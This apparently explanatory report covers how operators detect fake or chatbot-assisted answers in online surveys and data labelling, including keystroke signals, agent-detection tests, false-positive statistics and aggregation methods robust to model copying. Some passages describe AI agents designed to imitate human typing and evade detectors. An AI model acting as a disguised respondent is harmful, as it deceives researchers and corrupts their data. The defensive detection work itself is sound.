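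Xu and Malkin therefore used stricter rules. They flagged a participant who copied the survey's text and also pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once for every open question. These rules miss a person who retypes a chatbot's answer, and they can wrongly flag someone who drafts in a word processor. Telling contributors in advance to write in the answer box would prevent some of these wrongful flags.

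The content of pasted text also matters. Workers pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues collected, but many had copied phrases from the abstract they were summarising. The classifier attributed to a model ten of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, and none of the five fully typed summaries. The classifier did not use keystroke data, so the agreement between the two signals is better evidence than either alone.

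Keystrokes offer more direct evidence. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the number of keys pressed with the length of each answer, and the researchers then checked flagged answers by hand to see whether the person could have typed them. If someone submits 70 words after pressing 12 keys, the words came from somewhere else, though not necessarily from a chatbot.

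Zhang and colleagues also found that typing was the best single test. They looked for typing that was unusually fast or regular, too few keystrokes and suspicious pasting, while allowing for autocomplete. The test flagged every ordinary commercial agent and none of the 211 people. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, while Claude's filled the boxes without producing any keyboard signals, which was just as easy to notice. But Westwood designed his agent to imitate human typing.

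Switching windows is a poor signal on its own. Xu and Malkin found that counting window switches classified 79.9% of responses correctly, but a detector that never flagged anyone would have been right 76.9% of the time, because 153 of the 199 responses were not suspect.

Completion time can also mislead. Suspected model users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance. Operator averaged 6.6 minutes on a survey that the researchers finished in about 2.5. A filter for very fast answers still catches careless clicking, but it would have missed these contributors.

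Pointer movement distinguishes agents from people, but it doesn't show which people are using chatbots. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected model users clicked about as often as everyone else. In Prolific's test, humans made an average of 85 mouse movements per page, while most agents made between six and ten. The right threshold for flagging agents depends on the survey's length and layout, so an operator must set it for each task.

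Xu and Malkin found that blocking pasting did not necessarily improve the data. With pasting blocked on MTurk, they suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using a model, compared with 84% without the block. But 29% now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and another 14% left no keystroke record, perhaps because they had disabled the page's tracking code.

Politely asking participants not to use AI may be worth trying first. Xu and Malkin asked 50 participants on Prolific to promise not to use it, and their rules flagged none of them, compared with four of 50 who were not asked. The numbers are too small to show that the request caused the difference. When the page included this request, Claude's agent refused to take the survey in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's completed it in seven of 30.

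### Devices and networks

Some agents run on a company's servers and can be identified by their connection. All of Operator's sessions came from a narrow range of data-centre IP addresses, with nearly identical device settings. An agent that runs on a labeller's own laptop uses the labeller's home connection, so the connection can't distinguish the two.

Network addresses can also link accounts. In Xu and Malkin's study, 41% of MTurk participants came from closely related addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. Related addresses, like shared devices, can have an innocent explanation.

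A background CAPTCHA, which scores each visitor without showing a puzzle, failed to detect Operator in 2025. But in Prolific's later test, the version built into the survey software Qualtrics caught 96% of agents and wrongly flagged 7% of humans. Rilla and colleagues warn that a person can take over when an agent meets such a barrier, then hand control back.

Collecting these signals intrudes on contributors' privacy. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises operators to use keystroke logs to record whether someone typed or pasted, not sensitive content, and to check any use of network addresses against European data protection rules. An operator who wants only to compare the number of keystrokes with answer length can store just those two numbers for each answer.

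### Labels without text

Much of the data AI developers buy consists of clicks, such as a choice between two model answers. Text classifiers and paste rules don't work on these responses because they contain no written or pasted text. The operator can still use pointer movement, device and network signals, hidden instructions to pick an unlikely option, and trick questions placed among the real tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested how respondents moved a slider, but this was not among their five effective tests.

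Prolific's test roughly compares methods that work without text. The last column shows precision, calculated with the formula from the first section, for a pipeline where 10% of respondents are agents.

| Method | Agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Precision if 10% are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 72% |
| Background CAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 60% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 28% |
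| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 20% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% | 18% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% | 14% |

The visual illusions caught every agent, but nearly three-quarters of the people they flagged would be genuine, so a flag would be a bad reason to reject anyone. The reverse shibboleths did much worse here than in Zhang's study. Prolific counted "I don't know" as the human answer, and several agents gave it more often than the humans did.

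These methods do little to catch a labeller who reads a chatbot's choice on a phone and clicks it on a computer, because the mouse, device and connection all belong to a real person. An operator could ask for a typed reason for a random sample of labels, which would provide text and keystrokes to check. But this takes time, and labellers who made the choice themselves may use a chatbot to write the reason. Otherwise, the operator has to assess the choices directly, for example with gold questions (tasks whose correct answers the operator already knows) or with peer prediction, which scores labellers by how well their answers help predict other people's.

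Patterns in response times can easily mislead, though they are tempting to use because every click has a response time. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* is by researchers who had suggested, partly from response times, that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets. They now accept that, as a critic showed, those patterns were not enough to establish that bots had done so.

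### How common fabricated answers are

Estimates of how many people use models depend heavily on the platform, the task and the method of counting. The table shows when researchers collected the answers, except in the last three rows, which show the date of publication.

| Date | Platform | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | MTurk | Summaries that a classifier attributed to a model | 33–46% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
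| May–July 2025 | Prolific | People whose keystrokes did not account for their answers | About 9% | *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | People flagged by copy-paste rules or their own admission | 8% | Xu and Malkin |
| July–August 2025 | MTurk | The same | 84% | Xu and Malkin |
| October 2026 | Prolific | People who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6% | Zhang and colleagues |
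| October 2026 | Five other platforms | The same | 9–20% | Zhang and colleagues |
| October 2026 | MTurk | The same | 41% | Zhang and colleagues |

These figures don't form a trend. Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they had only 46 summaries. Allowing for chance, the true share could have been from 20% to 61%. Xu and Malkin's 8% on Prolific is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. Their MTurk figure includes people who said they had used AI but may only have been clicking at random.

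The counts also mix people who used chatbots with automated respondents. Xu and Malkin found no sign of browser agents, which were not yet widely available in summer 2025. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a Prolific-funded study, looked for automation among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor, while chatbots given the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that most of the flagged respondents were probably old-fashioned scripts.

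Zhang's higher figures may include people who broke the rules by looking up answers or pasting text. But excluding everyone who failed a test removed a distortion from the data. Asked whether using AI to complete surveys is ethical, MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. After the exclusions, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

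MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its rates of fabricated answers will apply to few new projects. Surveys shared through an open link can have higher rates. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey from September 2025 that was advertised through clinics and social media. The organisers expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in three weeks, and in the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334. They suspected that AI had generated most of them. If only the expected 60 were genuine, the base rate of fabricated responses was 97%.

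### The dispute over agents

Westwood and his critics agree that an agent can complete a survey, but disagree about whether agents are doing so on real platforms and whether the companies would notice. Rothschild and colleagues argue that Westwood tested his agent on individual surveys, while an agent on a real platform would also need an account with a believable history and a device that didn't look like any other user's. They add that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so nobody else can check the results. Two of the five critics have worked for or advised Prolific. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the critics' letter in May 2026.

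Prolific's main evidence is a test of its own detector, which looks for signs of automation in the respondent's browser. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector flagged all 125 surveys that agents completed and none of the 124 that humans completed. (Gordon's article gives 125 humans.) Prolific's own engineers had designed one of the five agents to avoid detection.

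Prolific sells this detector to its customers. Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to work on the study, that Prolific had a financial stake in the result, and that outsiders could not verify the result because the company hadn't given them access to the tool. His critics make a similar objection about his agent. Publishing the detector or the agent would help independent researchers, but it would also help people who want to fake surveys or avoid detection.

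The 125 agent surveys are also weaker evidence than 125 independent tests would be, because they came from only five agents, and 25 runs of the same agent will probably be caught or missed together. If the five had been a random sample of the agents in use, catching all five would still be consistent with missing up to 45% of agents, because a method that catches 55% of agents has about a 5% chance of catching all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). They were not a random sample, so even the 45% limit is uncertain.

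Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on Prolific's detector. They invited independent experts to build agents that could complete their survey undetected. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know what the survey contained, and every agent that ran unassisted on a strengthened version of Westwood's instructions. Detection fell to 67% for OpenAI's Atlas browser when a person assisted it, though a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed.

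A seventh agent escaped detection every time. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, but did not try to beat the background CAPTCHA because that would have broken the browser's terms. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that such an agent can't earn money. Someone who wants to change a result may not mind losing money, since 52 responses would be enough to flip any of the election polls discussed earlier and would cost about $324.

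The evidence so far favours Prolific's view of ordinary fraud on well-run panels and Westwood's view of what a determined attacker could do. An operator should keep the exact tests secret and change them regularly, because knowledge of them let the seventh agent escape detection.

### What a flag is worth

A detector that wrongly flags no one in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance that it flags none of 124 genuine respondents is (1 − f)¹²⁴. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 2.4%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to that at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of people tested gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Prolific would need to test about 3,000 genuine respondents without a wrong flag.

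Suppose the false-positive rate really is 2.4% and the detector catches every fake. If ten of 1,000 respondents are fake, it flags those ten and about 24 genuine people, so only about 30% of the people it flags are fake. If 300 are fake, it flags all 300 and about 17 genuine people, so about 95% of the people it flags are fake. A flag is fairly strong evidence of a fake in the second case, but only a reason to look more closely in the first.

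A vendor's claim about precision, the share of flags that are correct, therefore means little without the base rate in its test. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* reports 98.7% precision and a 0.6% false-positive rate for the company's separate check for AI-written text. At that false-positive rate, even if the check caught every AI-written answer, its precision would be about 90% where 5% of answers are AI-written and 63% where 1% are.

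The first section estimated base rates from failure rates on three survey platforms. The equation behind those estimates adds the fakes that a detector catches to the genuine contributions that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate).

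If a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags 12% of contributions, the true share of fabricated contributions is (0.12 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 12.8%. Among 1,000 contributions, about 128 are fabricated. The detector catches about 103 of them, misses about 25, and wrongly flags about 17 genuine contributions. The flagged share is close to the true share only because the misses roughly offset the wrong flags.

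With a sensitivity of 50%, the same 12% would imply a base rate of about 21%. If the formula gives a negative number, fewer people failed than the false-positive rate predicts, and the data offer no evidence of any fakes. Zhang's Prolific result is close to this case. The 6% who failed did not differ significantly from the 2.4% of in-person humans who failed, so the true share on Prolific could be zero. (This 2.4% is a measured rate, five people out of 211, and matches the upper limit from Prolific's test only by coincidence.)

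Gordon recommends combining several methods, but the results depend on how they are combined. If the mouse tracking and CAPTCHA tests in the table above make independent errors, flagging anyone who fails either test catches 99.8% of agents but also flags 10.7% of humans, while flagging only those who fail both catches 90% of agents and flags 0.3% of humans. If 10% of respondents are agents, only about half the flags are right under the first rule, compared with 97% under the second. In practice, errors are often correlated. A person using a touchscreen and an unusual browser might fail both tests, so the operator has to measure the combined rule's error rates rather than multiply the separate rates.

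### Testing a detector before use

An operator needs contributions whose origin is certain. The easiest fakes to get are planted ones, which trusted staff make by completing real tasks with chatbots and agents through the same interface that labellers use. For genuine examples, the operator can invite people to work under supervision or use answers from before chatbots existed. Old answers can test a text classifier but rarely come with keystroke records.

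Supervised people may behave differently from people at home. Xu and Malkin first tried their methods on 88 student volunteers, some of whom were told to use a chatbot. Online participants often browsed other websites during the survey, but the students did not, and some students pasted long chatbot answers without shortening them. A detector tuned on this group would probably look better than it is. The humans in Prolific's test had the highest approval ratings on the platform, so the false-positive rate for newcomers could be higher than the test found.

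The operator should test the detector on people whose normal habits resemble a flagged pattern. Someone who dictates answers presses few keys, and someone on a phone has no mouse pointer. People writing in a second language may use translation software and paste the result. If 5% of labellers dictate and the detector flags all of them, its overall false-positive rate may still look acceptable even though every dictating labeller loses work.

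The final test should use agents that were not used to choose the signals or set the thresholds. Prolific's in-house agent was useful for testing, but the same company built both the agent and the detector. Zhang and colleagues did better by bringing in outside designers. However, they chose their five best tests and measured the false-positive rate on the same 211 people, so the rate for a new group could be somewhat higher than 2.4%. An operator can avoid this by choosing tests on one group and measuring errors on another. The operator should also report results separately for each agent, because an average detection rate of 90% could mean that one agent in ten is never detected.

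Last year's detection results are a poor guide to current agents. Operator and Claude's browser agent, tested less than a year apart, gave opposite answers when asked whether they were AI and entered text in different ways. To keep checking its detector, the team running a pipeline could add 50 known fakes to the live queue each month. If the detector usually catches 45 but one month catches only 30, the team can investigate what changed before trusting that month's data. The planted answers need a private label so that they don't reach the final dataset.

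### Wrongful flags and appeals

Clients on labelling platforms often choose workers by approval rate, the share of their past work that clients accepted. Xu and Malkin recruited only people above 98%. If every client used a detector with a 2.4% false-positive rate and rejected all flagged work, an honest worker would have a 91% chance of at least one wrongful rejection over 100 tasks. Their approval rate would average 97.6%, too low to qualify for a study like Xu and Malkin's, so they could lose future work as well as the pay for rejected tasks.

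The operator can exclude a doubtful answer, losing one data point, and still pay the worker, who would lose money and reputation if the answer were rejected. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the workers they suspected of using a model. In their basic survey on Prolific, they paid $5 to four suspected model users. On MTurk, about $51 of the $61 they paid went to suspected users, so a company with thousands of tasks could not afford the same policy there. It could still pay for a worker's first flagged answer and withhold payment only after a pattern emerges.

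Waiting for a pattern also prevents many wrongful bans. With a 2.4% false-positive rate, an operator who bans at the first flag would ban 38% of honest workers within 20 tasks. Requiring three flags in 20 tasks would reduce this to about 1%. If the detector catches 80% of fakes, this rule would still catch almost anyone who fakes every answer. These figures hold only if wrong flags occur at random. A worker who always drafts in a word processor could collect three flags in three tasks.

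A flagged worker needs a way to appeal to a person who can review the evidence. Keystroke records help because the reviewer can see whether the worker could have typed the answer, whereas a text classifier's score of "92% AI" gives them no evidence to discuss. If the worker says they draft elsewhere, the reviewer can ask for the draft's edit history or set a short task to complete in the answer box. The operator should tell the worker what kind of behaviour caused the flag, such as pasting, but can keep the exact threshold and any hidden tests private.

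The operator should keep the answer while an appeal is open. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 12 of the 44 researchers who had found model-written answers kept such answers in the data and labelled them as suspect. The operator can then analyse the data with and without them, and remove the label if the worker turns out to be honest.

Protecting workers can also make real misuse harder to report. Xu and Malkin think researchers probably underreport misuse on Prolific because its rules on rejecting work are complicated and reports go through a support portal. They want easier reporting, with safeguards against abuse and lasting consequences for people who cheat. Easier reporting would be fairer if researchers had to attach their evidence, so that workers could respond to it.

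Appeals need not take much time. In the earlier example with ten fakes among 1,000 respondents, the detector flagged 34 people. If all 34 appealed and each case took ten minutes, a reviewer would need less than six hours. The outcomes would also test the detector under real conditions. If 20 of the 34 proved their innocence, the false-positive rate would be at least 2%, and probably higher, because some honest people would give up without appealing.

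## Scoring labellers when the right answer is unknown

Detectors can miss a labeller who copies a chatbot's choices by hand, so the operator also has to judge the labels. It can plant gold questions, whose answers it already knows, have several people label the same task, or use peer prediction to check how well each person's answers predict other people's. These methods are good at exposing guesswork, but copying from a model is harder to detect because the copied answers are often right and tend to agree with one another.

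### Gold questions

Suppose an operator mixes ten gold questions, whose answers it already knows, into each labeller's work. Each question has four options, and a labeller needs eight right answers to pass. Someone who answers each question correctly with probability p passes with probability

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

A random guesser has a p of 0.25 and about a 0.04% chance of passing, or one in 2,400. A language model that is right 90% of the time has about a 93% chance, but an honest person who is right 80% of the time has only a 68% chance, so the test favours people who delegate the work to the model. A pass mark of nine widens the gap, with a 74% chance of passing for the model and 38% for the honest person. With a pass mark of six, 97% of honest people pass and 98% of guessers still fail.

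Preference labels often have only two options, so a labeller who guesses at random gets at least eight out of ten questions right 5.5% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, that falls to 0.6%. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, because labellers can exploit a small set.

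They also recommend that gold questions have a clear answer and look like ordinary tasks. To find these in preference data, they used a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer and kept the pairs with the most confident predictions. In most of six datasets, the most confident tenth of predictions matched the human labels over 90% of the time. Experts can then review the selected pairs. In an experiment with 90 labellers on Prolific, these questions separated accurate labellers from inaccurate ones better than instructions such as "Please select the first option".

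Labellers adjust their effort to the test, which reduces the benefit of adding gold questions. Liu and colleagues analyse a company that pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing. If effort were fixed, the effect of luck on who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as the number of questions, n, grew. But a longer test identifies good work more reliably, so a labeller can reduce effort until the work is only just good enough. To keep effort at the desired level, the company has to move the pass mark closer to that level, and the variance of the result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 10 questions to 100 divides the variance by about 4.5.

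Another drawback of choosing questions that a reward model scores with high certainty is that a chatbot will probably get them right too, so they catch careless people but not people who delegate to one. To catch delegation, the operator needs questions that people usually get right and models usually get wrong. If honest people answer 80% of them correctly and a popular chatbot 30%, a pass mark of six out of ten lets through 97% of the honest people and 5% of those who copy the chatbot.

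If one model gets a question wrong, others may well get it wrong too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But newer models may get these questions right, so the operator has to keep retesting the questions on new models. Questions of taste have no correct answer, so a model can't get them wrong.

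### Repeated labels and the Dawid–Skene model

Repeated labelling doesn't require known answers. If five people label a yes-or-no task independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. The operator can improve on this by giving more weight to the more accurate labellers, but first has to identify them.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the truth. They were writing about medical records, in which different observers may record the same patient's details differently. Each observer gets a table of error rates, one row for each true answer. For example, a labeller might call 90% of toxic comments toxic, but also 30% of harmless ones. The estimate alternates between answers and labellers:

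1. Take the majority answer to each task as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each labeller's answers with the current guesses, and estimate that person's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each task.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In a yes-or-no task, a labeller with the same accuracy a on both answers gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). A labeller who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. If one 90% labeller says a comment is toxic and two 70% labellers say it isn't, the weighted vote is 2.2 to 1.7 for "toxic". That gives a probability of about 62% that the comment is toxic, whereas a simple majority vote would label it not toxic.

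### When labellers copy the same model

The method assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently. If three of the five instead paste answers from the same model, which is also right 80% of the time, they always form a majority, so the majority answer is right only 80% of the time. Yet the average agreement between two labellers rises from 68% to 78%, so an operator who uses agreement to measure quality would think the data had improved.

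A Dawid–Skene estimate makes this worse. The first guess at the truth is always the model's answer, so the three copiers appear 100% accurate. The two honest labellers agree with the model on 68% of tasks, so they appear 68% accurate, although they are as accurate as the model. The next round gives the copiers even more weight, and nothing changes after that. If the operator pays by estimated accuracy, it pays the copiers most.

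Two copiers among five labellers can control the estimated answers, even though they aren't a majority. Because they always give the same answer, they agree with the majority more often than the honest labellers do, so their estimated accuracy after the first round is 89%, compared with 79% for the three honest labellers. The copiers then have a combined weight of 4.2 against 4.0, so their answer wins even when all three honest labellers disagree with them, and further rounds increase their lead.

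| Labellers who copy one model | Average agreement between two labellers | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% | 94% |
| Two of five | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| Three of five | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| All five | 100% | 80% | 80% |

These figures are for a case in which the same five people label many yes-or-no tasks. If the group changes from task to task, copiers share tasks with a larger number of honest labellers, so the effect may be weaker.

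Gold questions can limit the damage. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, used a trusted set of answers both to set the starting error rates and to fix the truth for the tasks it covered. If ordinary tasks greatly outnumber gold ones, the operator in the two-copier example would also have to hold each person's error rates at their gold results, because later rounds would otherwise come to favour the copiers, even from correct starting rates. All five labellers would then have equal weight, and accuracy would return to 90%.

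With three copiers, equal weights still give 80% accuracy, and the method also overestimates the probability that its answer is right. If the copiers and one honest labeller outvote the other honest labeller, the method counts four independent votes against one and puts that probability at 98.5%. The correct count is two independent votes against one, which gives 80%. Counting the three copiers as a single vote would raise accuracy to 90%.

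The operator can find labellers who copy the same model by checking which gold questions people get wrong, as well as how many. Two independent labellers who are each right 80% of the time are both wrong on 4% of questions, while two with the same accuracy who copy the same model are both wrong on 20%. Over 50 gold questions, that is about two shared mistakes compared with ten. Honest people also share mistakes on misleading questions, so the operator should compare each pair with other pairs who answered the same questions.

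### Different models, similar mistakes

Copiers who use different models are not independent either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. They summarise a group of n judges by the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

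Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. The errors in ten judgements from five small open models had a correlation of about 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of independent judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

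*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no link between the models. In the Colombian law benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

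Statistical models can allow for shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of judges to capture agreement that the true answer doesn't explain. With six language models as judges, the best version of the model was right 90% of the time about whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. The gains were similar for judging toxicity (79% against 72%) and summaries (68% against 61%).

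Six judges form only 15 pairs, but 1,000 labellers form almost 500,000, most of which will have few tasks in common. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that if errors may depend on one another in any way, the labels alone can't determine anyone's error rate, however many are collected. Five people who agree may all be right or have all copied the same mistake. The operator therefore needs either some trusted answers or an assumption about how labellers go wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set, which can reveal both individual accuracy and shared mistakes.

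### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced peer prediction, a way of paying people for their ratings. The payments make honest reporting a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting if all the others report honestly.

Paying labellers simply for agreeing with each other does not work. Suppose two honest labellers both call a comment harmless 40% of the time, both call it toxic 30% of the time, and disagree otherwise, so they agree on 70% of comments. If they both called every comment harmless without reading it, they would agree on 100% and earn more.

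*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on a remedy by Dasgupta and Ghosh, in which the operator adds a point when two people agree on the same task and subtracts a point when their answers to two different tasks agree. Each honest labeller in the example says "harmless" 55% of the time, so their answers to different comments match 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, of the time. They agree on the same comment 70% of the time, so their average score is 0.70 − 0.505, or about 0.2. Two people who call everything harmless always agree, on the same comment and on different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

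Each labeller does best by answering honestly if the other person does too. Someone who always gives the same answer, or answers at random, scores zero on average, while someone who reads each comment and reports the opposite scores about −0.2. The scoring works because a labeller can't predict the other person's answer to a particular comment without reading it.

A chatbot removes that condition. If both labellers copy the same chatbot, and it labels 55% of comments harmless, their answers match on every shared comment and on 50.5% of pairs of different comments. They score about 0.5, more than twice the score for honest work. If one labeller goes back to honest work, the two sets of answers match less often and that labeller's score falls. Copying is therefore also an equilibrium, and it scores higher and takes less effort than honest work.

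Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown raised this problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). They proposed comparing a random share of each person's answers with those of a trusted evaluator, and paying a flat rate for the rest. They proved that this gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes, with fewer trusted answers. But a labeller who copies an accurate model will do well in these checks, just as they do on gold questions.

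*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a way to score answers to questions of opinion. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An honest person with an unusual opinion therefore has no reason to hide it. This is attractive for preference labels, but labellers have to do more work, and someone who takes their answer from a chatbot can get the prediction from it too.

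### Scoring what a model could not have supplied

An operator can use the same chatbots as the labellers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted peer prediction so that it rewards only agreement that a model's answers don't explain. (This is a different Zhang from the one whose tests for AI agents appear in the previous section.) Their method works as follows:

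1. The operator has a model label the tasks, or a sample of them.
2. It sorts the tasks into groups according to the model's label.
3. For each task that a labeller has done, it picks another person who did the same task, and adds a point if their answers agree.
4. It then picks another task from the same group that the second person did, and subtracts a point if that person's answer there agrees with the labeller's answer to the original task.
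5. It averages the points within each group, then combines the groups according to their share of the tasks.

On a rating scale, two different answers can count as agreement if they occur together more often than chance would predict. This rule comes from Shnayder and colleagues, who found that graders often give neighbouring grades to the same essay.

Suppose 70% of the comments a model has labelled toxic really are toxic. Two honest labellers who are each right 80% of the time agree on the same comment 68% of the time. Each says "toxic" 62% of the time, so their answers to different comments match 53% of the time. Their score is the difference, about 0.15. A labeller who copies the model says "toxic" to every one of these comments, so they match an honest peer 62% of the time whether the comments are the same or different, and they score zero. Two copiers always agree, on the same comment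 or different ones, so they also score zero.

In other words, honest labellers earn points by agreeing on where the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measure the information that two labellers share beyond the operator's model labels as

I(X; X′ | Z) = Σ P(z) Σ |P(x, x′ | z) − P(x | z)P(x′ | z)|.

X and X′ are the two labellers' own judgements, and Z is the label from the operator's model. The first sum runs over the model's possible labels and the second over every pair of answers. The measure is zero if the two judgements are independent among items with the same model label.

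### What the method guarantees

The strongest guarantee needs two assumptions. Once the operator knows its own model's label, a copier's model answer must reveal almost nothing more about the truth. Two copiers' answers must also be almost independent of each other, given the truth and the operator's label. If ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far each of two labellers violates the first assumption, and ε measures how far they violate the second, then no strategy can beat honest work by more than

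(ε + ε₁ + ε₂)k² + (ε₁ + ε₂)k³,

where k is the number of possible answers. Guessing and pure copying score strictly less than honest work, provided that honest labellers share more information than this margin.

The margin grows quickly with k. If all three violations are 0.01, the margin is 0.28 for yes-or-no questions and 3.25 for a five-point scale. The information measure cannot exceed 2, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the five-point scale.

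A more limited guarantee needs only the weaker assumption that two honest labellers share more information beyond the operator's labels than two copiers do, or than a copier and an honest labeller do. A labeller then scores higher by doing every task honestly than by doing some honestly and guessing or copying the rest. The guarantee does not cover someone who does a task and then blends their judgement with the model's. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which such blending scores higher than honest work, though few people would do the work and then spend extra effort disguising it.

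The researchers checked these assumptions with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models. The strong assumptions generally failed, because two separate runs of the same model remained correlated even after allowing for a third run. The weaker assumption held in nearly every test in which the operator and the copier used the same model. The exception was GPT-4 on preference data, where two copiers shared slightly more information (0.256) than two people did (0.225). This exception is important because many AI developers buy preference data.

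### Results on simulated copiers

Nobody has a large dataset that records which labellers copied, so Zhang and colleagues simulated copiers in two real datasets. In the first, MTurk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers labelling each comment. In the second, people recruited through Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of model answers on a five-point scale, with two ordinary labellers and two experts for each pair.

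The researchers replaced up to 20% of the labellers with copiers, up to 20% with random guessers, and up to 20% with people who nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured success by AUC, here the chance that an honest labeller scores higher than a fake one. The table shows the average AUC with GPT-4 copiers and, in brackets, the 10th percentile across trials.

| Labels | Simple agreement | Ordinary peer prediction | Dawid–Skene | Zhang's method |
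|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The new method has a small advantage on hateful, offensive and toxic comments, where ordinary peer prediction already worked well, and a large one on preference data. In the worst trials on preference data, the older methods fell below 0.5, meaning they ranked fakes above honest people more often than not. Dawid–Skene beat the new method on preference data when the copiers used GPT-3.5 (0.96 against 0.91) or the small model Phi (0.97 against 0.93). The new method's main strength is that it rarely fails badly, which matters to an operator who doesn't know what kinds of fakes are present.

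The operator needs model labels for only some of the tasks. Labelling half of them was enough to beat ordinary peer prediction in all but one of the combinations tested, and a fifth was enough in some cases.

The simulation treats every original labeller as honest, although some may have been careless or copied answers themselves. If so, the method would look worse than it is. But the simulated copiers copied every answer, which makes them easier to catch than people who copy only some.

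### Where the method fails

An operator may not know which model its labellers use. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each labeller against several models and keeping the lowest score, since a copier should score badly against at least one. They tested this with copiers who chose between two models, but the operator had sampled both. Taking the lowest of several noisy scores also lowers honest labellers' scores, so the operator has to set a new threshold each time it adds a model.

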